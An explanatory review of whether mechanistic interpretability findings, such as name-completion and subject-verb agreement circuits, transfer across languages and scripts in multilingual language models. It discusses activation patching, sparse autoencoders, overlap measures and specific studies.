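# Whether interpretability findings transfer across languages, scripts and cultures in multilingual language models

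## What it means for an interpretability finding to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers look for the parts of a trained language model that do a particular job, then test their guess by interfering with those parts while the model runs. They mostly do this on English text, but the large models in everyday use handle dozens of other languages with the same weights. Nearly every result therefore leaves open how the model works in those other languages. For example, if a researcher finds the component that makes a model write "speaks" rather than "speak" after "she", it is unclear what this shows about the model when it writes Spanish, Chinese or Serbian.

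We may learn very little about other languages from finding a component that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. Spanish verbs also change with their subject (*ella habla*, *ellas hablan*), so the model could use the same component there or a different one. Chinese verbs keep one form whatever their subject, so there is no agreement for a component to handle. Serbian verbs do agree with their subjects, but Serbian has two alphabets, and a component that responds to *govori* ("speaks") in Latin letters might not respond to *говори*, the same word in Cyrillic.

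### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. The language model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then predicts the next token. For example, "speaks" is a good prediction after "she", and "speak" is a good prediction after "they".

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives at a position but adds to it, in two steps that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write out roughly as follows:

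x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much each component contributed to the final prediction. The sum at "she" must contain the information that the subject is singular, or the model could not then write "speaks".

The feed-forward part works on each position separately, while the many attention heads in each layer move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head selects which positions to read and determines what to copy from them, and these two functions are separable. In "The teacher with the red bags speaks", the verb must agree with "teacher", but the nearest noun when the model predicts the verb is the plural "bags". Some head has to copy the grammatical number of "teacher" from five words before the verb. That head, together with whatever later turns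 "singular" into a preference for "speaks", would make up a circuit, which is a small set of components that together carry out a given behaviour.

Once researchers have found a candidate circuit, they need to test it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, check the proposal against the model's behaviour, and revise it if the check fails. The standard check is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The teacher", saves the output of the suspected head, then runs the model on "The teachers" with the saved output in place of the head's own. The researcher then measures how much the patch changes the probability of "speaks". If the probability rises sharply, the head carries grammatical number. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding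 Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses how a patch can produce a misleading effect by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in the model's normal working.

Ablation, a less precise method, removes the head's contribution or replaces it with an average value, then tests whether the model makes more agreement errors. If it does, the head was necessary, at least for those sentences. If it does not, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may have compensated.

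Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds the model's activation vector as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and each a is how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes almost all the strengths to zero. The directions are the SAE's features, and researchers hope that each represents one concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that a few hundred features are active at a time, out of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. It also notes that the reconstruction is never perfect, so the features miss some of what the model computes. To label a feature, a person, or often another language model, reads the texts that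 activate it most strongly and writes a description such as "singular subject". If all those texts are in English, applying the label to any other language is a guess.

### Four senses of "transfer"

The word "transfer" covers several claims that need different evidence. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) addresses a closely related problem, the transfer of findings from one model to another, and asks what would make two circuits "the same". He answers that they can correspond in their function, their position within the network, when they appear during training, how they interact with other components, or which region of the weights they occupy. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary between separately trained models, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head of layer twelve in one model to match the same-numbered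 head in another.

Comparing two languages within a single model presents a different difficulty. The fifth head of layer twelve, for example, is the same component in English and Spanish, and it is easy to show that it is active in both. It is harder to determine whether it performs the same function in both. The following four terms help with this.

*Overlap* means that the same components or features are active or important in two languages. For example, a researcher ranks the heads that matter for agreement in English, does the same for Spanish, and counts the heads that appear on both lists.

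*Role similarity* means that the shared components behave alike. If a head attends from the verb's position to the subject in English, it should also attend to the subject in Spanish, rather than to, say, the nearest noun. Attention patterns alone do not establish a head's role. Trott argues that for heads that attend to the preceding token, showing this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for assigning them that function.

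*Causal transfer* means that an intervention derived in one language has the predicted effect in another. For example, a researcher uses English sentences to find a change to the residual stream that turns a plural subject into a singular one, applies that change while the model processes Spanish, and checks whether *hablan* becomes *habla*.

*Label validity* means that a feature's description stays true. A feature labeled "singular subject" should be active on singular subjects in Spanish and in both Serbian alphabets, and inactive on plural ones.

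A finding can transfer in one of these senses but not another, so they don't form a hierarchy with label validity at the top. For example, a label can be accurate in six languages for a feature that doesn't affect the output in any of them, and an intervention can work in Spanish even though the feature's label is wrong.

In an invented example, a researcher finds ten attention heads that matter for agreement in English, and one of them, head H, seems to matter most. H attends to the subject when the model must produce the verb. Ablating H lowers accuracy on English agreement from 95% to 60%, and patching its output from "The teacher" into a run on "The teachers" changes "speak" to "speaks". Ranking heads the same way on Spanish sentences identifies eight of the same ten, including H, so the finding easily passes a test of overlap. H also attends to the subject in Spanish. But when the researcher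 copies H's output from the English singular sentence into a run on *Los profesores*, the model still writes *hablan* instead of the expected *habla*.

The patch may have failed in Spanish for several reasons. Spanish marks number on the article as well as the noun (*el profesor*, *los profesores*), whereas English "the" has a single form, so another head may pick up the plural from *los* and outweigh H. H may instead copy something else from Spanish subjects, perhaps gender. Or H may carry number in Spanish along a different direction in the residual stream, so that later components cannot use the English value. The patch may also have been applied incorrectly, for example to the wrong token. The failed patch does not distinguish between these explanations or prove that the two languages use separate mechanisms. But a paper that claimed "English and Spanish share an agreement circuit" on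 the basis of eight heads in ten would mislead anyone who hoped to correct the model's Spanish with an intervention from English.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined.

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If an English sentence activates 10 features, its Spanish translation activates 10, and 6 of these are shared, then the two sentences activate 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 different features in total. The score is 6/14, or about 0.43. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no features in common score 0.

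*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies the method. For each text, the researchers pass the residual stream at the final token through an SAE and list every feature with an activation above zero. They then compute the index for pairs of texts, separately at each layer. The index counts a barely active feature as much as a strongly active one, but the type of SAE they use reduces this problem by setting a feature to zero unless it clears a threshold learned for that feature.

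Whether 0.43 is high depends on how unrelated sentences score. Random overlap is too low a baseline. In an SAE with 20,000 features of which each sentence activates 200, two sentences with randomly chosen features would share about 2 on average (200 × 200 / 20,000), for a score near 0.005. Real sentences can share many more, because some features are active on nearly any text, and others on any text in Latin letters or at the end of any sentence. In the earlier example with 10 features per sentence, suppose the English sentence shares 5 features with a Spanish sentence about something else. That unrelated pair scores 5/15, or 0.33, so most of the translation's 0.43 has nothing to do with meaning. If the unrelated pair shares only one feature, it scores 1/19, or about 0.05, and the translation's 0.43 is strong evidence that something about the content is common to both languages.

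So the score needs a baseline, which researchers have to measure on real sentences because they cannot calculate it from the size of the SAE. The baseline also has to match the comparison. For an English sentence and its Spanish translation, the control should be an unrelated Spanish sentence, preferably of similar length and genre. If the control were a French recipe, the translation might score higher because of the difference in language or genre, not because it shares the English sentence's meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* follows this principle in comparing pairs of texts that differ in script, language or wording while the other properties stay fixed. It uses random partners that share only surface properties with the text as the baseline for script and language, and compares the scores for rewordings with the ceiling of 1.0, the score of a text compared with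 itself.

The index also depends on the sizes of the sets. If one sentence activates 10 features and its translation activates 20, the score cannot exceed 10/20, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one. A language that activates more features will therefore look further from English than it is.

### Why languages are hard to compare

Tokenisers usually learn their units from text that is mostly English, so they tend to split the same sentence into more pieces in other languages, especially those written in other scripts. This complicates patching, which copies a value from a position in one run to the corresponding position in another. "The teacher" and "The teachers" line up token by token, but if the tokeniser splits *profesores* in two, the researcher must decide which half receives the patch. Using only the final token of each text avoids this problem, but may mean comparing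 a whole word in one language with only a word ending in another.

Differences in grammar also make transfer hard to test. Chinese verbs do not mark their subject's number, so a researcher cannot test an English agreement circuit on Chinese agreement and has to ask a looser question, such as whether the same heads track the subject for any purpose. Spanish and Serbian often omit the subject pronoun, so the word that the English head attends to may be missing from the sentence. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) lists differences in script and word order among the field's particular difficulties, along with the scarcity of data for most of the world's languages.

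That scarcity affects both the model and the tools used to study it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, pooled 1,557 accuracy scores on grammatical tests from 76 studies of 113 languages. They found that accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital support, meaning the availability of data and language technology. A circuit is unlikely to transfer to a language whose grammar the model gets wrong, so an experiment that doesn't check accuracy first may mistake a weak model for a separate mechanism. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which uses a tool related to the SAE, warns that such tools must be trained on a balanced mix of languages for a fair comparison, because otherwise their features favour the dominant languages. If an SAE was trained mostly on English, low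 overlap for Serbian could mean that the model handles Serbian differently, or only that the SAE never learned the Serbian features.

### How far the research rests on English

The best count comes from the same review by Graichen and colleagues, which covers 337 articles, up to July 2025, on grammatical knowledge in transformer language models. English was the only language tested in 69% of them and was included in 91%. Of the 140 articles that the reviewers class as mechanistic, 79% reported clear evidence of grammatical knowledge inside the model, but the great majority of that evidence came from work on English alone. Two thirds of all the studies used monolingual models, mostly English ones, where the question of transfer between languages does not arise. Only 19% intervened on the model, and observation alone cannot establish causal transfer.

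These figures cover only grammar, and they may overstate the imbalance somewhat because the reviewers searched with English keywords and expect to have missed work in other languages. Surveys with a different scope also found an imbalance in the same direction. Resck and colleagues found that researchers mostly take methods developed for English, or for a few languages with plentiful data, and apply them to other languages with little or no adaptation. Advanced work on African and Asian languages was especially rare. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, found a growing gap in safety research too, with very little attention even to well-resourced languages other than English. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* lists the monolingual bias of the literature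 among its limitations and states that its conclusions about linguistic mechanisms may not hold for languages with little data or a very different structure.

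## Completing a name and forming the past tense in English and Chinese

One way to test whether a mechanism carries over to another language is to start with a circuit that researchers already understand in English. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with one of the best-known circuits in the field, which completes a sentence with the right person's name. They then studied a second task, forming the past tense, which requires changing the verb in English but not in Chinese. They posted the main results in October 2024.

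### How a model picks the right name

Researchers call the first task indirect object identification. The model reads "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. "Susan" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the model needs some way to rule out "Susan".

Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, an English model from 2019, does this. Zhang and colleagues summarise the circuit in three steps.

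1. *Detect the repeated name.* At the second "Susan", duplicate token heads attend back to the first one and record that the name has already occurred. Other heads get the same result by a longer route. A previous token head records, at the word after the first "Susan", that "Susan" came just before it, and an induction head at the second "Susan" finds that record.
2. *Suppress it.* At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") pick up this information and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "Susan".
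3. *Copy the other name.* Name mover heads attend from "to" back to the names. With "Susan" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its probability.

The circuit also has negative name mover heads, which attend to the same names but lower the probability of the correct one (*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, 2025). *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) lists 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9) as the name movers in GPT-2 small.

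This description comes from path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. The method needs a second sentence to pair with the Susan sentence, usually one that replaces the second "Susan" with an unrelated name, as in "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats in this version, so the context doesn't favor "Mary" over "Susan". The researcher patches one head's output from the Peter sentence into the Susan sentence and measures how far the preference for "Mary" falls.

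In the first round, the researcher lets the change affect only the final prediction, which identifies the name movers, the heads that write the answer directly. In the next round, the researcher lets the change affect only the name movers, which identifies the S-inhibition heads that feed them. Further rounds trace the circuit back to the early layers in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn that the resulting circuit depends heavily on how the researcher builds the sentence pairs.

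### The same heads in both languages

The English material came from fifteen sentence templates. ChatGPT translated the templates and names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. In 约翰把小吃给了 ("John gave the snack to"), the recipient comes last, as in English, so the task is almost the same in both languages apart from the words and script.

The main model was BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. It ranked the right name above the wrong one in 100% of the English sentences and 95% of the Chinese ones, and the right name was its top prediction in 96% and 93% respectively. Poor performance in Chinese would therefore be unlikely to explain a difference between the circuits.

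Zhang and colleagues measured overlap with a second method, information flow routes, which calculates how much each head contributes to the residual stream and needs no sentence pairs. They ran 50 sentences in each language and counted how often each head's contribution passed a threshold. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72, while the counts for English name completion and an unrelated English task, forming the past tense, had a correlation of 0.48. The model's use of its heads thus depended more on the task than on the language.

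The control also shows how much similarity there is between different tasks. Many of the heads common to the two English tasks were also active in Chinese, and the researchers suspect that these are general-purpose. Circuits can overlap heavily even when their tasks differ. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the English name circuit uses most of the same components as the circuit for naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier.

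Path patching, done separately in English and Chinese, produced a diagram of 38 attention heads in six roles, and most of these heads play the same role in both languages. The researchers checked some of the roles on sequences of random tokens, where meaning could not affect the results. For example, they measured whether the supposed duplicate token heads attend to an earlier copy of the same token.

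This is good evidence that the heads overlap and play similar roles in the two languages, and the patching shows that they matter in each. Neither result establishes causal transfer. That would have required copying the output of, say, an S-inhibition head from an English run into a Chinese run and checking that it still suppressed the repeated name.

### Models trained separately

BLOOM learned both languages together, which might explain why it uses the same heads for them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a compressed version of CPM, a model trained on Chinese alone. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.5% of cases and CPM did so in 84.5%, though the right name was CPM's top prediction only 57.5% of the time.

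Both models had duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads, connected in much the same way. When the researchers ablated CPM's S-inhibition head, its name movers began to promote both names, as the English account predicts. The one difference between the circuits was that CPM had a copy suppression head instead of negative name movers. This head takes information directly from the duplicate token heads and lowers the probability of the repeated name.

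So similar circuits can arise without any shared training, and the task or the architecture may push models towards this solution. If an English model and a Chinese model each develop the three steps independently, a bilingual model could have developed them twice, in two separate sets of heads. BLOOM mostly has one set, which the monolingual models cannot explain. The comparison is biased, though, because the researchers searched CPM for roles that Wang and colleagues had already defined in GPT-2, and such a search is more likely to find a familiar algorithm than an unfamiliar one.

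### Where the grammars differ

Unlike Chinese verbs, English verbs change form in the past tense. For the second task, Zhang and colleagues had the model supply the final verb in sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked". In the Chinese version (现在我…。昨天我也…。), the same verb form fills both gaps, so the model only has to repeat it. They used 62 regular English verbs and their translations, each a single token. BLOOM did badly on the Chinese version, so they switched to Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained with a strong focus on both languages.

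Path patching on the English sentences pointed to heads 19.4 and 19.5, which promote past-tense words in general, including "was", "were" and unrelated verbs. A separate analysis of which words each head promotes found three "copy heads" that promote all forms of the target verb, its synonyms and its antonyms. The researchers then ablated each group of heads, as well as the feed-forward parts of the last four layers. They measured the effects of ablating the heads as changes in rank among the model's possible next tokens.

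| Ablated components | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | Present-tense forms rise 83 places on average; the correct past form hardly moves | Correct verb rises about 5 places |
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | Past forms fall 142 places, present forms 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Late feed-forward parts | Correct verb is the top prediction in 18% of cases, down from 58% | 24%, down from 25% |

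The clearest result came from removing the feed-forward parts. The model's accuracy in preferring the English past form to the present form fell from 97% to 47%, about chance. In Chinese, the change in the top prediction amounted to roughly one verb in 62. The Chinese score started low, but it could have fallen much further, and removing the copy heads did damage performance on the Chinese task. The model therefore seems to use shared heads to choose the verb and late feed-forward parts to put it into the English past tense.

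The evidence for the importance of the past-tense heads is weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe them as crucial to the English task, yet removing them left the correct answer at roughly the same rank. The heads seem to suppress the present-tense form, which became the second most likely token after their removal. The average changes in rank also need careful interpretation, because a few verbs with very large changes can dominate them.

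Calling these heads "English only" is also too strong. The words they promote include Chinese verbs ending in 了, a particle that often marks a completed action, and they still represent the past when the input is Chinese. The Chinese sentences in the experiment did not call for that particle, and a task that did might depend on the same heads. The researchers also could not look for components that serve only Chinese, because the Chinese verb has no second form for building a sentence pair. Subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish is a better test of whether languages share mechanisms for inflection, because both languages inflect their verbs.

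### How much the circuit varies within English

The control in the name experiment kept the language fixed and changed the task. The experiment had no comparison that changed only the wording, so the correlation of 0.72 is hard to interpret. If two phrasings of the English sentence also gave about 0.72, switching to Chinese would add no measurable difference. If they gave 0.95, the model would be using the heads quite differently in Chinese.

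Research had already suggested that wording matters. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* found subtle differences in how GPT-2 handled "When Mary and John…" and "When John and Mary…", even when the answer to both was "Mary". On other English tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that prompts with examples and prompts with instructions shared 73% of their task-specific heads on average. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) noted that few researchers had tested a circuit on prompts unlike those used to find it, and that those tests were often limited.

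Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied this variation directly in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They wrote 3,000 English prompts for the name task, 100 for each combination of fifteen wordings and two name orders. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, they traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

Their method looks at what causes a head to attend where it does. How strongly a head at position d attends to an earlier position s depends on a score:

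score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix given by the head's weights. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into a sum:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like a channel through which the head matches whatever lies along direction u at one position with whatever lies along direction v at the other, and σ sets the match's weight. The researchers can also tell which earlier component wrote into each channel. They remove the largest contributions one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold, and call the removed contributions "signals". Two prompts can therefore use the same heads but have different circuits if different signals direct those heads.

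Franco and colleagues measured the distance between two prompts as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their circuits, then grouped the prompts that lay close together. GPT-2's circuits grouped cleanly by name order but not clearly by wording. Pythia's grouped by wording, and name order made little difference. Gemma's showed no clear grouping by either.

In GPT-2, the split centres on name mover 9.9, an attention head that does the same job in both groups. However, the signals that reach it at the word "to" point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which causes head 9.9 to attend to that name. When the recipient comes first, that feature would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about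 sentence structure. A language model wrote these feature descriptions, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

Whether such differences matter in practice depends on whether a circuit found with one kind of sentence explains the model's behaviour on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on seven English variants of the name task, including both name orders, a passive version, a version with three people, and one with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. They scored each circuit C by its faithfulness:

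f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component neutralised. A circuit that accounts for all the behaviour scores 1. A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test sentences could explain.

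There were 21 comparisons between pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits transferred in both directions in 3 comparisons, in only one direction in 14, and in neither direction in 4. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction between the two name orders. The circuit from sentences with the recipient first scored 0.52 on sentences with the opposite order, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those sentences. The circuit from the opposite order scored 0.55 on recipient-first sentences, compared with 0.59 for their own circuit. When letters replaced the names, circuits transferred in neither direction in any of the three models.

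The circuits in the four complete failures still had a Jaccard overlap of 0.30 to 0.47, measured over the connections between components. Two random sets of connections would score 0.026, while circuits found separately from two halves of a single variant's prompts scored 0.58, which serves as a practical maximum. Two circuits can therefore overlap far more than chance predicts, and fairly close to that maximum, even when neither explains the other's behaviour.

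Rai and colleagues also found that pooling prompts can hide such differences. They gave a circuit-finding method a set of prompts that was half name sentences and half sequences to be continued by repetition. In GPT-2, the method returned one circuit that scored 0.63 on both tasks, although the circuit for repetition alone scored −0.47 on names. Zhang and colleagues pooled fifteen templates to find the name circuits they compared, so each circuit may combine several mechanisms. Two such circuits can contain the same heads even if the model uses those heads differently from one sentence to the next.

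The 2024 result therefore holds as a finding about heads and their broad roles. The measurements do not establish its stronger claim, that the model uses a single circuit whatever the language. Franco and colleagues come closest to testing that claim, with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, again in both name orders. In both models they tried, mGPT and Gemma-2 2B, most of the same heads and feed-forward parts were active in all four languages, which agrees with the earlier finding, but the signals were often specific to a language.

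How much the language mattered depended on the model. mGPT's circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so swapping two names within English generally changed the circuit more than translating the sentence into Spanish. Gemma's circuits grouped by language, not by name order. In both models, circuits differed more between languages that were grammatically further apart, with correlations of 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma. These correlations are based on six language pairs, and the researchers call them suggestive. All four languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so it is still unclear whether the same signals direct the shared heads in English and Chinese.

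## Subject-verb agreement, from English and Spanish to 29 languages

Subject-verb agreement is nearly the same task for a model in many languages. Early comparisons between languages looked at individual neurons. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, ranked neurons by how much each one shifted a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. In XGLM, a small multilingual model, the 30 strongest neurons overlapped between languages more than chance would predict, but most were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, languages rarely shared these neurons. De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, did find significant overlap in multilingual BERT across five languages, but they counted units that respond to grammatical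 number, which do not necessarily affect the model's choice of verb.

Neither study took an intervention from one language and applied it in another. That test came in 2024, with English and Spanish.

### A number signal common to English and Spanish

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied Gemma 2B, a small 18-layer model from Google. Its tokeniser has about 256,000 tokens, enough to keep many Spanish words whole. The English test sentences put a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager has" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager have". A typical Spanish pair was *El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era* ("The engineer who helped the singer was") and its plural, *Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante eran*. The model had to predict the last word, which was always a form of "to be"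 or "to have".

They found the circuit in each language by activation patching, copying activations from the model's run on one sentence of a pair (the clean run) into its run on the other (the corrupted run). They measured how much this changed the difference between the two verbs' logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities.

In both English and Spanish, information about grammatical number started at the subject noun and reached the final position at layer 13. Head 13.7 (layer 13, head 7) had the largest effect. Head 17.4 also supported the correct verb, and head 17.7 worked against it, in both languages. Head 13.7 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, while 17.4 concentrates on the subject noun. In English, words after the subject, such as "that", already carry information about the subject by the middle layers, so head 13.7 may pick up the number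 from them.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked for the direction along which the outputs of head 13.7 vary most, to see what the head adds to the residual stream. In each language, this direction separates singular subjects from plural ones. A single neuron, number 2069 in the feed-forward part of layer 13, then responds to this signal. It promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when its activation is negative. It does the same for the Spanish verbs in the test.

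The next step was to test causal transfer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction, d, from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output, or subtracted it, while the model read Spanish:

new output = old output ± α·d

Here α scales the direction to the size of the head's normal output. Adding the English direction made the model prefer the plural verb after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it made the model prefer the singular verb after plural ones. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce these opposite effects. In the one printed example, *eran* and *son* ("were", "are") replaced *era* and *es* ("was", "is"), and most of the other likely next words also stayed the same.

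This is stronger evidence than the name-completion experiments provided, because the intervention came from one language and worked in the other. But the result is narrow, because the test covered only two verbs in two related European languages, and the reversal is an average that may not hold for every sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found counterparts to head 13.7 in Gemma 7B (head 22.6) and Gemma 2 2B (head 19.3). In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. For singular subjects, it weakened the preference for the correct verb.

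The later parts of the circuit also differ somewhat between the languages. The feed-forward part of the last layer contributes noticeably more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons, number 1138, is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. Neuron 2069 is less reliable for verbs in those languages. Even after a *singular* subject, it promotes some plural verbs, including Spanish *continúan* ("they continue") and Italian *sembrano* ("they seem"). So the two languages share the number signal in Gemma 2B, but some of the neurons that turn it into a verb ending mainly affect verbs in languages other than English.

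### One prompt for every language

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 languages in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (August 2026). In 24 of these languages, the verb changes with the subject in the contrasts they tested. It does not change with the subject in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between because it adds an ending only in the third person singular ("he speaks").

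They ran the experiment on six trained models from five families: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. They compared languages only within each model.

The English prompt resembles a line from a grammar book: "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He", which the model should continue with "speaks". The researchers wrote an equivalent in each language, always with an explicit pronoun, although speakers of Spanish or Italian would usually leave it out. They chose this wording because it gave the correct verb form the highest probability in early trials.

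Two filters then reduced the list of verbs. First, the two forms in a pair had to differ only in their last token. The Spanish verb *meter* ("to put") passes, because the tokeniser splits *meto* into "met" and "o", and *metes* into "met" and "es". *Conocer* ("to know") fails, because *conozco* and *conoces* already differ in their second token. Second, the model had to produce the right form. Gidi and colleagues dropped a language from a model's results if fewer than 50 prompts remained, which removed five of the original 34 languages entirely (Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh). The remaining combinations of language and model had between 96 and 2,400 usable prompts, and the researchers patched 50 of these for each contrast.

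For *meter* ("to put"), the clean prompt might end in *Yo met*, which "o" completes as "I put", and the corrupted prompt in *Tú met*, which "es" completes as "you put". The researchers patch each head in turn from the *Yo* run into the *Tú* run and check how far the model moves towards "o".

### Two measures of recovery

The simpler measure is *target-logit recovery*, the rise in the logit of the clean ending when the researchers patch a head:

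target-logit recovery = logit of "o" after the patch − logit of "o" before it

The recovery is averaged over the 50 prompts. If the logit of "o" rises from 4 to 5.5, the recovery is 1.5. This measure does not include changes in the logit of "es", so it cannot distinguish a head that selects the first-person ending from one that makes every verb ending more likely.

*Minimal-pair recovery* takes both endings into account. It starts from the contrast Δ, the logit of "o" minus the logit of "es", and asks how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes:

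minimal-pair recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Suppose Δ is 3 in the clean run, where the model correctly gives "o" a higher logit than "es", and −2 in the corrupted run, where "es" has the higher logit. If patching a head brings Δ to 0.5, it has raised Δ by 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5 out of a possible 3 − (−2) = 5, so the recovery is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The recovery would be 1 if the patch closed the whole gap, and 0 if it raised the logits of both endings by 1.5, even though the target-logit recovery would then be 1.5.

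Minimal-pair recovery requires a verb with two different endings to compare. The Swedish for "speak" is *talar* whatever the subject, so there is no contrast to restore. Gidi and colleagues therefore had to use target-logit recovery for any comparison that included the four languages without agreement.

Either measure gives one number per head, which the researchers arrange in a grid of layers and heads. To compare two languages, they take the absolute value of every number and correlate the two grids. A high correlation means the same heads matter in both languages.

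All this patching is within one language, from one Spanish run to another or one Finnish run to another. The experiment therefore measures how much the heads that affect the verb overlap across languages, and does not test causal transfer.

### Sharing among languages that conjugate

Across the 24 languages with agreement, minimal-pair recovery had a mean correlation of 0.59 between languages. Gidi and colleagues break this result down by the pair of subjects contrasted and by which subject's verb form the patch was meant to restore.

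| Subjects | English verbs | Spanish verbs | Restoring the first form | Restoring the second form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | speak / speak | *hablo / hablas* | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| I / he | speak / speaks | *hablo / habla* | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| we / they | speak / speak | *hablamos / hablan* | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| he / they | speaks / speak | *habla / hablan* | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The correlations are all positive, and high values are not confined to close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese. But they vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32 over 11,622 comparisons, so some pairs of languages use nearly the same heads and others share few. As in the name experiment, the mean correlation is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for two sets of prompts in the same language.

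When measured by target-logit recovery, the same languages were less alike and varied more. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share the mechanisms for choosing an ending across languages more than the mechanisms for predicting the verb form in general.

In every model family, target-logit recovery was also much more strongly correlated between two languages that both conjugate than between one that does and one that doesn't. Ancestry is unlikely to explain the difference, because Danish, Norwegian and Swedish lack agreement even though they are closely related to Icelandic, which has it.

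The low scores for languages without agreement need careful interpretation, however. When the clean and corrupted prompts have the same answer, a patch has no ending to restore, so the grid may consist largely of small incidental effects. Two such grids would correlate weakly whatever the model was doing. The Swedish result suggests that the agreement heads play little role in Swedish, but it is not evidence that Swedish uses different heads for a comparable task.

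English is more informative because it belongs to both groups. In all six models, its grids were closer to those of the conjugating languages when one of the subjects was "he", which requires a verb ending. The shift was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM, and smallest in Mistral and Llama 2. This is probably not because languages in general agree more on those contrasts. Among the conjugating languages, the mean correlation in the table is 0.59 both for the contrasts that English marks and for those it doesn't, though these figures come from minimal-pair recovery and the English comparison used target-logit recovery. Some of the shift may still occur because there is nothing to restore in "I speak" and "you speak". But English verbs with an ending seem to depend on many of the same heads as verbs in the conjugating languages.

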